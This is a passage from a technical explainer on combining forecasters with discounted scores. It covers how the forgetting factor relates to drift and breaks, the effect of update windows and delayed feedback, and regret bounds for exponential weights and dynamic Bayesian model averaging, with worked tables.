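| 0.9 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.98 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

At the best setting, luck and lag contribute about equally to the error. The typical error is still 7 points, too large to reliably tell a 55% forecaster from a 60% one. It changes little near that setting, staying at or below 8 points for any γ between 0.96 and 0.99.

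Nau's example has a similarly flat minimum. He forecasts a series of 99 values whose level rises and falls in cycles. The typical error is 121 when he always predicts the overall average and 122 when he always predicts the latest value. Discount factors of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 give typical errors of 106, 99.6, 98.4 and 101. He argues that the last three differ too little to matter and that other considerations, such as how smooth the forecasts should be, can decide between them. He computed these errors on the same data he used to pick the best factor, but that can hardly explain why the errors at the two extremes are so much larger.

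The formula q = (1 − γ)²/γ also gives the rate of drift at which a given discount factor would be the best choice. For daily hits near 55%, that drift is about 2.6 points a day for γ = 0.95 and 11 points a day for γ = 0.8. A hit rate that drifted by 11 points a day would typically move 45 points in about two weeks, so it could not stay between 0 and 100% for long. No plausible gradual drift would justify γ = 0.8 for single daily hits. The 0.8 in Dong's dynABE is milder because dynABE applies it once per update instead of once per day. Even γ = 0.98 implies a drift of 1 point a day, which adds up to about 16 points over 250 trading days and is probably faster than most forecasters' skill changes.

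Forgetting factors in regression models have a similar interpretation. A common shortcut is to divide the variance of the current estimate by γ before each new observation. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to adding drift. The added variance is (1 − γ)/γ times the current variance, so the assumed drift is largest when the estimate is least certain. Yusupova and colleagues also point this out. The shortcut saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that a forecaster's skill changes faster when their record is short, and there is no particular reason why it should.

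### When skill jumps or returns to an average

Skill may change abruptly instead of drifting. Pesaran and colleagues show that after a single break of known date and size, the best weights are equal and high for all observations since the break, and equal but lower for all earlier ones. The earlier observations are misleading, but there are many of them, so they still help to average out noise.

In one of their examples, the mean of a series of 100 observations shifts by one standard deviation of its noise ten periods before the end. Compared with equal weights on all observations, exponential weights with γ = 0.95 reduce the mean squared forecast error by 12%, and the best step weights reduce it by 40%.

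For hits, a shift of one standard deviation would be a fall of 50 percentage points in the hit rate, which is hardly realistic. For a fall of 10 points with the same timing, their formulas give these typical errors in the estimated hit rate.

| Weights on the 100 scores | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10.3 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 10.0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.98 | 9.7 |
| Best step weights | 9.2 |
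| Only the ten scores since the break | 15.7 |

The shape of the weights makes little difference here because ten hits or misses carry little information, but throwing away everything from before the break is by far the worst choice. The best step weights also require knowing exactly when the break happened and how large it was.

In practice, nobody knows these things in advance, and break dates are hard to estimate. Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly. The largest improvements over equal weights came from weights that average over all possible break dates. These weights shrink as scores age, but not at a constant rate. In a record of 100 scores, a score's weight halves over the first ten periods, then takes about 22 more to halve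 again.

Yusupova and colleagues simulated a case in which the lag is much worse. The correct model changed after 100 periods and again after 200, and they weighted three models by how well each had predicted the data. With a factor of 0.99, the first model kept nearly all the weight for all 300 periods. By the first change, the other models' weights were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and they could not recover. With a factor of 0.9, the weights responded slowly to the first change but did not respond to the second. The researchers conclude that when calm periods alternate with abrupt changes, no single factor is best throughout.

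Skill may also return to a long-run level. Suppose a forecaster's hit rate varies around 55%, typically by 5 points, and half of any deviation disappears within 34 days. The hit rate still moves by about 1 point a day, as in the random-walk example, but γ = 0.98 is no longer the right choice. The discounted hit rate now has a typical error of 6.1 points, compared with 5.0 for always assuming 55%. Slower discounting narrows the difference but never eliminates it. The best method gives 29% of the weight to discounted scores and 71% to the long-run level, and its typical error is 4.6 points.

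This may be one reason equal weights are hard to beat. If the forecasters have similar long-run skill, ignoring their scores amounts to weighting them equally. In the example, even the best use of daily scores improves only slightly on equal weighting.

### Estimating the drift

Finding the best decay rate requires knowing how fast skill drifts, and day-to-day scores contain almost no information about this. With hit rates near 55%, luck alone gives the difference between two consecutive scores a variance of 4,950 squared points, and a drift of 1 point a day raises it only to 4,951.

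Longer stretches give more information about drift. Luck alone makes the hit rates in two neighboring 100-day blocks differ by about 7 points, and a drift of 1 point a day raises the difference to about 11. But 1,000 daily scores give only nine of these comparisons, so the estimate of the drift is still very uncertain. Pooling the comparisons across forecasters helps if their skill drifts at similar rates.

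Failing to separate drift from luck can also make the estimates less accurate. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) tested a filter that had to estimate its own noise level while tracking a changing relationship. The filter counted part of the error caused by drift as noise, so it adapted too little when it most needed to adapt.

The rate of drift may change over time. Shephard lets q vary in a model of US inflation, so the best discount factor varies too. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* runs several fixed discount factors side by side and weights them according to their losses, which avoids estimating the drift.

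## What does the length of the update window change?

Changing the update window f, the time between recomputations of the weights, can change how old the weights get before new ones replace them and how many new scores enter at each recomputation. It also changes how far back the record reaches if old scores shrink by a fixed factor per update rather than per period.

### A fixed factor per update

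The worked example with forecasters A, B and C multiplied each old score by g = 0.8 at every update. For a window of f periods, with one score per period, the equivalent factor per period is γ = g^(1/f), so with g fixed, a longer window means slower forgetting. The effective sample size of the record is f × (1 + g)/(1 − g), which is 9f at g = 0.8.

| Window f | Equivalent γ per period | Half-life (periods) | Effective sample size |
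|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 15.5 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.989 | 62 | 180 |
| 60 | 0.996 | 186 | 540 |

With daily scores, windows of 5, 20 and 60 trading days are roughly a week, a month and a quarter. Moving from weekly to quarterly updates without changing g therefore makes the memory 12 times longer. Tuning f with g fixed mostly tunes the memory. Dong did this with dynABE, and the chosen windows of 5, 12 and 40 days implied effective sample sizes of 45, 108 and 360.

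Such a search can give a misleading answer. In the earlier example, the forecaster's hit rate is near 55% and drifts by 1 point a day, and the best γ is about 0.98. With g fixed at 0.8, the typical error in the estimated hit rate is 8.3 points for a window of 5 days, 7.4 for 10 days, 8.3 for 20 days and 13.0 for 60 days. A search over f would pick 10 days, but only because that window's effective sample size of 90 is close to the ideal 99, not because updating every two weeks is better than updating every week. Daily updates with γ = 0.98 give a smaller error, 7.1 points.

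### What remains when the memory is fixed

Holding γ at 0.98 per period and computing g from the window length separates the two effects. For windows of 5, 20 and 60 periods, g is 0.90, 0.67 and 0.30. If the calculation also discounts scores by age within the window, the weights just after an update are the same as with daily updating. Counting every hit in the latest window as 1, as the worked example did, makes little difference for short windows, but at f = 60 it raises the effective sample size from 99 to 111.

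The remaining effect is that the weights go stale between updates. They are fresh in the first period after an update and f − 1 periods old in the last, so on average they are (f − 1)/2 periods older than they would be with updates every period. In the drifting example, each extra day of age adds one squared point to an error variance of about 50.

| Window f | g | Average extra age of weights (days) | Typical error in hit rate (points) | Typical change at an update from luck alone (points) |
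|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 2 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 29.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Weekly updating barely hurts the combined forecast here because it adds only two days to the scores' mean age of 49 days. Quarterly updating hurts it more, especially if skill changes abruptly. A forecaster whose skill drops the day after a quarterly update keeps the old weight for almost three months.

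The last column shows the effect of adding many scores at once. At each update, new scores make up a share 1 − g of the record, or 10% for a weekly window and 70% for a quarterly one. Less frequent updates therefore bring larger but fewer jumps. Over 60 days, the typical changes from luck add up to about 60 points with daily updates, 26 with weekly updates and 6 with a single quarterly update.

Updating the weights less often does not protect against luck. At any given update, the record is as noisy as it would have been with daily updates, and a long window keeps the resulting estimate in use for longer. Only a longer memory, meaning slower decay of past scores, makes the estimate less noisy.

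### Outcomes that arrive late

Nobody can score a forecast for h periods ahead until h periods have passed, so the newest available score is always for a forecast made h periods ago. If the weights are updated every f periods, the newest score they use is for a forecast that is, on average, h + (f − 1)/2 periods old. For forecasts 20 trading days ahead, that average is 20 days with daily updates, 22 with weekly updates and 49.5 with quarterly updates. Moving from weekly to daily updates therefore shortens the lag by only two days.

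Long horizons also make consecutive forecasts overlap, so the effective sample size overstates how much information their scores carry. If the quantity follows a random walk and the forecasters can't predict its steps, errors from 20-day forecasts issued k days apart have a correlation of 1 − k/20. For normally distributed errors, the correlation between the squared errors is the square of that. At γ = 0.98, this makes the variance of the discounted average about 12 times as large as it would be with independent scores, which reduces the effective sample size from 99 to about 8.

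Overlap makes frequent updating look more informative about forecasters than it is. A single price jump affects 20 consecutive scores, so with weekly updates, four or five recomputations in a row add scores that mostly reflect the same event.

### What theory says about delay

Researchers in online learning, where a method makes a series of predictions and adjusts after each outcome, measure the effect of delay as extra regret. Regret here is the combination's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, delay only adds to regret, by an amount that depends on how many scores are outstanding. They also found that delay multiplies regret if the outcomes can follow any pattern.

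The multiplication comes from a method by Weinberger and Ordentlich for cases where D more forecasts fall due before the score of any one forecast arrives. They run D + 1 separate copies of a weighting method in turn, so each copy has its latest score before it forecasts again. Each copy makes T/(D + 1) of the T forecasts. Regret in such problems typically grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the total is proportional to (D + 1) × √(T/(D + 1)) = √((D + 1)T). With D = 3, that is twice the regret without delay. No method can guarantee a better rate, because the pattern of outcomes might change every D + 1 periods, and the scores from each pattern would then always arrive after it had ended.

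Running separate copies wastes data, since each sees only a fraction of the scores. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, instead use one set of exponential weights, based on whichever scores have arrived. For K forecasters, losses between 0 and H, and an average delay of D periods, they prove that regret is at most

(ln K)/η + ηH²T/8 + ηH²TD/4.

The last term is the loss that delay adds to the bound. It is proportional to the learning rate η because a missing score matters more when the weights react strongly to each score. Minimizing the sum therefore gives a smaller η than without delay, by a factor of √(1 + 2D), and a bound larger by the same factor, which is 6.4 for a delay of 20 periods. If η stays at the value that is best without delay, the bound for that delay is 21 times larger than without delay.

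The same formula applies to update windows. Holding back scores until the end of a window of f periods delays them by (f − 1)/2 periods on average, and substituting this for D turns √(1 + 2D) into √f. Updating weekly instead of daily multiplies the bound by 2.2, and updating quarterly multiplies it by 7.7. These factors describe worst-case guarantees without discounting, and the drifting example suggests that the usual effect is much smaller. Someone who updates rarely, or whose outcomes arrive late, should react less strongly to each score.

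Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, split regret into a learning part that doesn't depend on delay and a part that delay causes. The regret from delay also depends on the shape of the loss. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) shows that, for a class of curved losses, the regret from a fixed delay grows at most with the logarithm of T rather than its square root. This class includes squared error when forecasts and outcomes are bounded.

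### Evidence from influenza forecasts

The closest thing to a test of rare against frequent updating comes from US influenza forecasts. McAndrew and Reich (2019), in *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, combined 21 models that predicted the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead, for the whole country and ten regions. They compared three ways of setting the weights over seven seasons, from 2011/12 to 2017/18:

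- equal weights;
- fixed weights, estimated from all earlier seasons and left unchanged until the season ended;
- weekly weights, which started equal and used only scores from the current season.

For the weekly weights, they used a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible sets of weights, centered here on equal weights. It acts like imaginary observations that support every model equally. They set the number of imaginary observations to 8% of the real ones because that gave the best results in 2010/11, a season they left out of the comparison. Because the prior grows along with the data, equal weights make up about 7% of the combination throughout the season.

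The table shows differences in the average log score. The score here is the logarithm without the minus sign, so positive numbers favor weekly weights.

| Season | Weekly minus equal | Weekly minus fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011/12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 2012/13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2013/14 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2014/15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2015/16 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 2016/17 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2017/18 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

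Weekly weights beat equal weights in every season. A difference of 0.21 means the weekly combination typically gave about 23% more probability to what happened. But the differences between weekly and fixed weights are tiny, and none is statistically significant.

The two methods also used different data, so update frequency may still matter. The fixed weights drew on up to seven earlier seasons, while the weekly weights had a few months of scores at most. The fixed weights did better early in the season, and the weekly ones caught up within about ten weeks. The fixed weights also improved relative to the weekly ones as more past seasons became available. A small amount of recent data seems to have been about as useful as a large amount of old data. McAndrew and Reich suggest combining the two methods by starting each season from the fixed weights instead of equal ones, which would be worth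 trying.

A later study of 27 models, *A Cluster-Aggregate-Pool (CAP) Ensemble Algorithm* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), describes the same three kinds of weights but reports results only for equal and weekly ones, so it doesn't settle the matter. Weekly weights reduced a version of the Brier score from 0.69 with equal weights to 0.60. When the researchers first grouped similar models and kept one from each group, weekly weights reduced the score by less, from 0.66 to 0.61.

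### Evidence from subseasonal weather forecasts

Subseasonal forecasts look a few weeks ahead, and their scores are few and arrive late. Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, combined six models' forecasts of temperature and rainfall in the western United States for 2011–2020. There were 26 forecast dates a year, and two or three forecasts went out before the first of them was scored. Their best method, DORM+, bases each model's weight on how much it has outperformed the combination so far, and it has no learning rate to tune. The table shows the typical size of the errors (root mean squared error).

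| Forecast | DORM+ | Best single model in hindsight | Worst single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, 3–4 weeks ahead | 21.675 | 21.973 | 23.344 |
| Rainfall, 5–6 weeks ahead | 21.838 | 21.993 | 23.257 |
| Temperature, 3–4 weeks ahead | 2.247 | 2.253 | 2.508 |
| Temperature, 5–6 weeks ahead | 2.303 | 2.270 | 2.569 |

DORM+ did slightly better than the best model on three tasks and 1.5% worse on the fourth, even though nobody knew in advance which model would be best. With so few scores, the results depended on how much the scores changed the weights. When forecasting temperature three to four weeks ahead, DORM+ did better than both a cautious method that kept the weights almost equal and an aggressive one that changed them a lot.

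Flaspohler and colleagues also tested separate copies taking turns. On temperature five to six weeks ahead, four copies of DORM+ had an error of 2.315, about 0.5% higher than the 2.303 of a single copy that used every score. The single copy had the lower error on all four tasks. The difference is small, but it supports the view that splitting up a short record is a bad way to deal with delay.

Guessing the missing feedback works better. In forecasts of rainfall three to four weeks ahead, several kinds of guess did better than none, and the best overall was to assume that every outstanding forecast would turn out like the latest scored one. In effect, this counts the latest score several times, so it resembles forgetting older scores faster.

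Gonzalez, Brayshaw and Ziel (2021), in *A new approach to extended-range multi-model forecasting*, give the strongest evidence for changing the weights often. They forecast weather-driven UK electricity demand up to five weeks ahead for 2002–2010, using two forecasting systems as the main inputs. They updated the weights at every forecast step, with a forgetting factor tuned on data from 2000 and 2001. Compared with an equal average of the two systems, the updated weights reduced the loss by about 5% in week 2 and by 7–16% in weeks 3 to 5.

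Some of that gain comes from having more predictors, because the updated combinations could use up to 21, including past climate data. A more informative comparison is with the best constant weights, which Gonzalez and colleagues calculated in hindsight for the 12 predictors that came from the two systems. Forecasters could not have known these weights in advance, but most of the updated combinations still beat them in weeks 3 to 5. The hindsight weights were better in week 1, and neither approach was clearly better in week 2.

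The gains are largest at the longest horizons, which is surprising because the delay in scoring should hurt most there. With two forecasts a week, about ten more go out before anyone can score a forecast for week 5. The article's main text doesn't state whether the updates waited for the outcomes. If they didn't, the weights used information that a live system would not have had, and the gains at long horizons are probably overstated.

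None of these studies varies the update window while keeping the memory and the data the same. This experiment would be easy to run on any of their datasets.

### Other reasons to update rarely

The amount of computation is seldom a reason to choose one update window over another. Gonzalez and colleagues describe their methods as needing little computation, and Korotin and colleagues' basic method needs only one multiplication per forecaster for each new score. Collecting and checking the outcomes may take far more work than the calculation.

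Data revisions are a better reason. The influenza percentages change every week after first publication and become final only several weeks after the season ends. Weekly weights therefore rely on provisional outcomes, and a model can look good one week and worse the next without having made a new forecast. The fixed weights used only final data. Because the running score S doesn't store individual hits, correcting it for revisions also requires keeping the old forecasts and scoring them again.

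Frequent changes in the weights are also harder to explain to users. When McAndrew and Reich made the prior very weak, the combination swung between giving nearly all the weight to one model and nearly all to another. Such swings may mean very little when the models make similar forecasts. Wei and colleagues show that very different weights then fit the past almost equally well, so shifting weight between the models hardly changes the combined forecast. Users might still want to know why the leading model lost its place.

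However, steady weights don't always require rare updates. In the macroeconomic forecasts of *From Many Models, One*, some weights settled after the 2008 financial crisis and then changed slowly, even though the method kept updating them. The paper points out that stable weights make a combination easier to interpret, but leaves open whether they reduce accuracy.

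## How is this related to exponential-weights algorithms and Bayesian averaging?

The exponential weights in the worked example come from a branch of online learning called prediction with expert advice. In each period, several forecasters (the "experts") issue forecasts, and a method combines them into one. The outcome then determines the loss of each forecaster and of the combination. The theory assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, and an opponent could even choose them to make the combination perform badly. Its main results are upper limits on regret that hold for every possible sequence of outcomes.

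Without discounting, the standard rule makes each weight proportional to exp(−η × cumulative loss). Because the exponential of a sum is a product, we can update the weights without the full record by multiplying each one by exp(−η × newest loss) and rescaling them to sum to one.

### Discounting as a power of the old weights

With discounting, the new cumulative loss is γ × old loss + newest loss. Putting this into the exponential gives

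exp(−η × new loss) = [exp(−η × old loss)]^γ × exp(−η × newest loss).

Discounting past losses is the same as raising the old weights to the power γ before multiplying in the newest result. The worked example used g = 0.8 per update and η = 0.5, with hits in place of losses. The third window then changes the weights as follows.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after window 2 | 0.581 | 0.158 | 0.261 |
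| Raised to the power 0.8 and rescaled | 0.532 | 0.188 | 0.280 |
| Multiplied by exp(0.5 × hits in window 3) and rescaled | 0.290 | 0.459 | 0.252 |

The last row matches the exponential weights found earlier from the running scores. The middle row shows the effect of forgetting alone. Raising the weights to a power below 1 brings them closer to equal, and the new hits then spread them out again.

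### A loss bound that survives discounting

Chernov and Zhdanov (2014), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, analyze this rule in a setting where the discount factor can change every period and the combining method receives its value only just before forecasting. This allows what they call mild restarts, where the factor is 1 most of the time and drops close to 0 at a critical moment, such as a known structural break.

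Their first theorem needs a condition on the loss. Take any set of forecasts and any weights p that sum to one. There must be a single forecast whose loss ℓ, whatever the outcome, satisfies

ℓ ≤ −(1/η) × ln Σ p_k exp(−η ℓ_k),

where ℓ_k is the loss of forecaster k. The log score meets this condition with η = 1, and the weighted average of the probabilities is the forecast that does it. Squared error meets it with η = 2/R², where R is the width of the range in which outcomes can fall. That gives η = 2 for the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, and η = 0.125 for inflation that is certain to stay between 0 and 4%.

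Under this condition, the combination's discounted loss never exceeds that of any of the K forecasters by more than (ln K)/η. The proof uses v_k = exp(η(L − L_k)), where L is the combination's discounted loss and L_k is forecaster k's. This quantity is proportional to forecaster k's weight, and it is above 1 when forecaster k has a lower discounted loss than the combination.

1. Before the first forecast all losses are zero, so every v_k is 1 and their average is 1.
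2. Discounting raises every v_k to the power γ. For γ between 0 and 1 the function x^γ is concave, so the average of the powers is at most the power of the average. An average that was at most 1 therefore stays at most 1. (The paper calls the function convex, but the inequality it uses is the right one.)
3. The new losses multiply each v_k by exp(η(ℓ − ℓ_k)). By the condition above, the combination can choose its forecast so that the weighted average of these factors is at most 1 for every outcome. The average of the v_k is still at most 1.
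4. The v_k are K positive numbers with an average of at most 1, so none of them exceeds K. If exp(η(L − L_k)) ≤ K, then L − L_k ≤ ln K/η.

Discounting enters only at step 2, where it does no harm, so the limit is the same as without it. But a discounted loss effectively covers fewer periods, so the limit per period is larger. The discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.98. With ten forecasters and the Brier score, the limit is ln 10/2 = 1.15, or 0.023 per period. Without discounting, it would be about 0.001 per period over 1,000 forecasts. For comparison, the average scores of MacKay's two forecasters, who always say 50% and 60% when the truth is 50%, differ by only 0.01.

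For the Brier score with η = 2, the weighted average of the forecasts does not always satisfy the condition, so Chernov and Zhdanov use a slightly different formula that does. If two equally weighted forecasters say 90% and 50%, their formula gives 67%, while the weighted average gives 70%. The weighted average always satisfies the condition only if η is at most 0.5, and at that value the limit is four times as large, at 0.092 per period.

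The theorem also allows unequal starting weights. A forecaster who starts with weight w has a limit of ln(1/w)/η instead of ln K/η. One good use is to enter the simple average as an extra forecaster. If the simple average starts with half the total weight, the combination's Brier score is at most 0.007 per period worse than the simple average's at γ = 0.98. In this version the starting weights stay outside the power, so they don't fade.

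### Bounded losses and short memories

Some losses never meet the condition for a limit of this kind. One is the absolute error |p − y| of a probability forecast p, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For these, Chernov and Zhdanov prove a second theorem, which requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that some forecast does at least as well as the weighted average loss. The combination's discounted loss then exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

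√(ln K/(1 − γ)).

The proof uses a learning rate that changes over time and approaches 2√((1 − γ) ln K) as the record grows. For ten forecasters at γ = 0.98, this limit is about 0.43.

Dividing by the total weight 1/(1 − γ) gives an average per period of √((1 − γ) ln K), or 0.21 for ten forecasters at γ = 0.98. The undiscounted rule has the same limit after 50 forecasts, but its limit keeps shrinking as forecasts accumulate and reaches 0.05 after 1,000, while the discounted limit stays at 0.21.

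| γ | Limit on average excess loss, ten forecasters | Lead of the luckiest of ten coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A forecaster who always says 50% has an absolute error of 0.5 in every period, so no one can beat it by more than 0.5. The theorem's guarantee at γ = 0.8 is therefore weaker than the one you would get by ignoring all the forecasters and always saying 50%, and at γ = 0.9 it is only slightly stronger.

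The last column shows that part of this weakness is unavoidable. Suppose ten forecasters each make their forecasts by independent coin flips. The best of them in hindsight will typically have a discounted hit rate 8 points above 50% at γ = 0.98 and 26 points above at γ = 0.8. There was no way to identify that forecaster in advance, so any combination's regret is at least that large. Regret against the best forecaster in hindsight always includes this luck, and it includes more when the memory is short.

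A gap remains between the two columns. Chernov and Zhdanov leave open how good a limit is possible when the discount factor is fixed in advance. They also compare their limit with Freund and Hsu's limit for NormalHedge, a method that works without being given the number of forecasters. For ten forecasters, the NormalHedge limit is about 3.3 times as large.

A majority vote on up-or-down calls falls outside the second theorem. A small shift in weight between the sides can turn a hit into a miss, so the vote's loss can exceed the forecasters' weighted average loss. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gokcesu and Kozat, 2022) describes how to avoid this by following one forecaster drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. Limits like the theorem's then apply to the expected number of misses. Few people would want to forecast that way. The alternative is to report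 the weight on each side as a probability, which keeps information that a vote discards.

### How far the weights can concentrate

If one forecaster's average loss is lower than another's by δ, the gap between their undiscounted cumulative losses grows by δ per period. The ratio of their weights after T periods is exp(ηδT), so the better forecaster eventually gets nearly all the weight, even if δ is tiny. With discounting, the gap settles at δ/(1 − γ) and the ratio at exp(ηδ/(1 − γ)).

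Suppose the better forecaster's hit rate is 5 percentage points higher (δ = 0.05) and η = 1. Without random variation in the scores, the weights would settle as follows.

| γ | Ratio of weights | Better forecaster's weight against one rival | Better forecaster's weight against nine equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
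| 0.98 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 148 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With η fixed, the same edge in skill barely affects the weights at γ = 0.9 but almost entirely determines them at γ = 0.99. Tuning γ without adjusting η therefore also changes how strongly the weights favor the leading forecaster. Some of the apparent benefit of a shorter memory may come from flatter weights, which a smaller η would also produce.

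The ratio of the forecasters' weights settles at a level that depends on the learning rate η and the decay rate γ only through η/(1 − γ), so η = 0.2 with γ = 0.98 gives the same 1.65 as η = 1 with γ = 0.9. The weights are noisier with γ = 0.9, but they respond to a real change about five times as fast. If the forecasters' luck is independent and their hit rates are near 55%, the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.5 in both cases, but luck typically moves it by 0.7 when γ = 0.98 and by 1.6 when γ = 0.9.

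The learning rate from the second theorem partly reflects this, because it shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.98 with ten forecasters, η = 0.43 gives a ratio of about 2.9 for the 5-point edge, compared with 12 in the table.

### Bayesian averaging with forgetting

Bayesian model averaging gives each of K models a prior probability of being the true one, often 1/K. After each outcome, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to that outcome, then rescales. If one model gave rain a 70% chance, another gave it 50%, and it rains, equal weights become 0.583 and 0.417. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding log scores, so these weights are proportional to exp(−cumulative log score), which is the exponential rule with η = 1. Sancetta (2005), in *Forecasting Distributions with Experts Advice*, gives this Bayesian reading of the algorithm only for η =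 1.

Standard Bayesian averaging assumes that one model is true throughout. In *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010) let the true model change over time. For K models, the full Bayesian treatment requires specifying a table of K² probabilities of moving between models. They replaced this table with forgetting, which raises the old model probabilities to a power slightly below 1. This flattens the probabilities to reflect some doubt about whether last period's best model is still the best. They show that the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities is then a discounted sum of the differences in their log scores. With a power of 1 and no forgetting inside the models, the method reduces to standard Bayesian averaging.

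They applied the method to a mill that rolls metal strip to a target thickness. The mill records its settings every 4 cm, but a gauge measures the thickness of a given piece only 24 samples later, so the operators need a prediction in the meantime. The data covered 19,058 samples. Raftery and colleagues tried the three regression models already in use and a larger set of 17, with a forgetting factor of 0.99 throughout.

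| Method | Mean squared error, samples 26–200 | Mean squared error, later samples |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three models | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| The other two models | 243.6 and 345.5 | 26.2 and 26.8 |
| Dynamic averaging, 3 models | 76.1 | 20.7 |
| Dynamic averaging, 17 models | 68.9 | 20.6 |

Averaging 17 models cut the error by 11% in the unstable early stretch and made almost no difference afterward. Raftery and colleagues suggest that simple models received more weight early on, before there was enough data to estimate the complex ones. Results changed little for forgetting factors between 0.97 and 0.995.

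Their simulations illustrate the concentration limit. In one, the same model generated all 19,058 samples but had the highest probability only 73% of the time. At a factor of 0.99, the weights depend on the equivalent of about 199 scores. That was often too few to separate the true model from several competitors that contained it as a special case and predicted nearly as well.

Zhao, Xie and West (2015), in *Dynamic Dependence Networks*, regard that failure to settle as a strength. They note that standard Bayesian probabilities eventually concentrate on a single model and can leave very little weight on models that will be useful later. They call the remedy power discounting, which they say has a long history in Bayesian forecasting. Using daily prices of 13 currencies, commodities and stock indices from 2000 to 2011, they used the evidence to choose among factors from 0.95 to 1. Factors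 below 1 clearly beat a factor of 1.

Yusupova and colleagues report that Dangl and Halling, and several later papers, don't discount the model probabilities (they use a factor of 1) and give old data less weight only when estimating each model's regression coefficients. Catania and Nonejad (2016), in *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance*, write that 0.98, 0.99 and 1 all work well for the model probabilities in many applications, and that the forgetting inside the models often matters more. Someone weighting outside forecasts, such as those from a survey of economists, can't use forgetting inside the models.

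### What happens at the extremes of the discount factor

Dynamic Model Averaging differs from the plain discounted sum only in that it also discounts the newest score, which matters when the discount factor γ is small. As Onorante and Raftery (2018) describe in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, the method multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave the latest outcome, then raises the result to the power γ before making the next forecast. In that forecast, the newest score therefore has weight γ instead of 1, and the one before it has weight γ².

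| Discount factor | Plain discounted sum | Dynamic Model Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All scores count fully | All scores count fully |
| 0.98 | Scores count 1, 0.98, 0.96, … | Scores count 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, … |
| 0.5 | Scores count 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | Scores count 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … |
| Close to 0 | Only the newest score counts | Equal weights |

The extra factor works exactly like a learning rate of γ instead of 1. Its effect is negligible at γ = 0.99, but at 0.5 it halves the logarithm of every weight ratio. Near 0, Dynamic Model Averaging ignores the record and returns the simple average, while the other method favors whoever did best last time, which is about the noisiest weighting possible. Very small discount factors therefore mean different things depending on which formula the software uses. If a search in a Dynamic Model Averaging program drifts toward 0, the result is probably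 equal weights, not a very short memory.

### The small constant

Raftery and colleagues' formula also adds a small constant, c = 0.001/K, to each probability after raising it to the power γ and before rescaling. This stops a few strange observations from pushing a model's probability so low that the computer rounds it to zero.

Yusupova and colleagues found that this safeguard has a large effect despite its small size. In the earlier simulation, where the correct model changed every 100 periods, the three models were normal distributions with means of 1, 0 and −2.5 and variances of 4, 0.64 and 0.09. The failures to adapt came from runs with c = 0. With c = 10⁻²⁰, the weights adapted to both changes for every forgetting factor they tried, although with a factor of 0.99 they took about 50 periods to start moving after the first change. The weights moved faster with c = 0.001/3 and a factor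 of 0.99 than with c = 10⁻²⁰ and a factor of 0.9. Yusupova and colleagues concluded that the choice of c is at least as important as the choice of forgetting factor.

The expected log scores explain why. During the first 100 periods, the first model's expected log score is about 2.5 higher per period than the second's. After the change, the second model's is higher by 0.62 per period, so it needs a long time to make up the deficit. The constant limits the deficit to about 46 with c = 10⁻²⁰ and 8 with c = 0.001/3. Dividing the deficit by 0.62 gives the approximate number of periods, ignoring luck and rounding, before the second model overtakes the first.

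| Forgetting factor | c = 0 | c = 10⁻²⁰ | c = 0.001/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 126 | 55 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 15 | 8 |

With a forgetting factor of 0.99 and no constant, the second model would need 126 periods, but the next change comes after 100. With the largest constant, the forgetting factor hardly matters. However, the weights are then noisier in calm periods, as Yusupova and colleagues also found.

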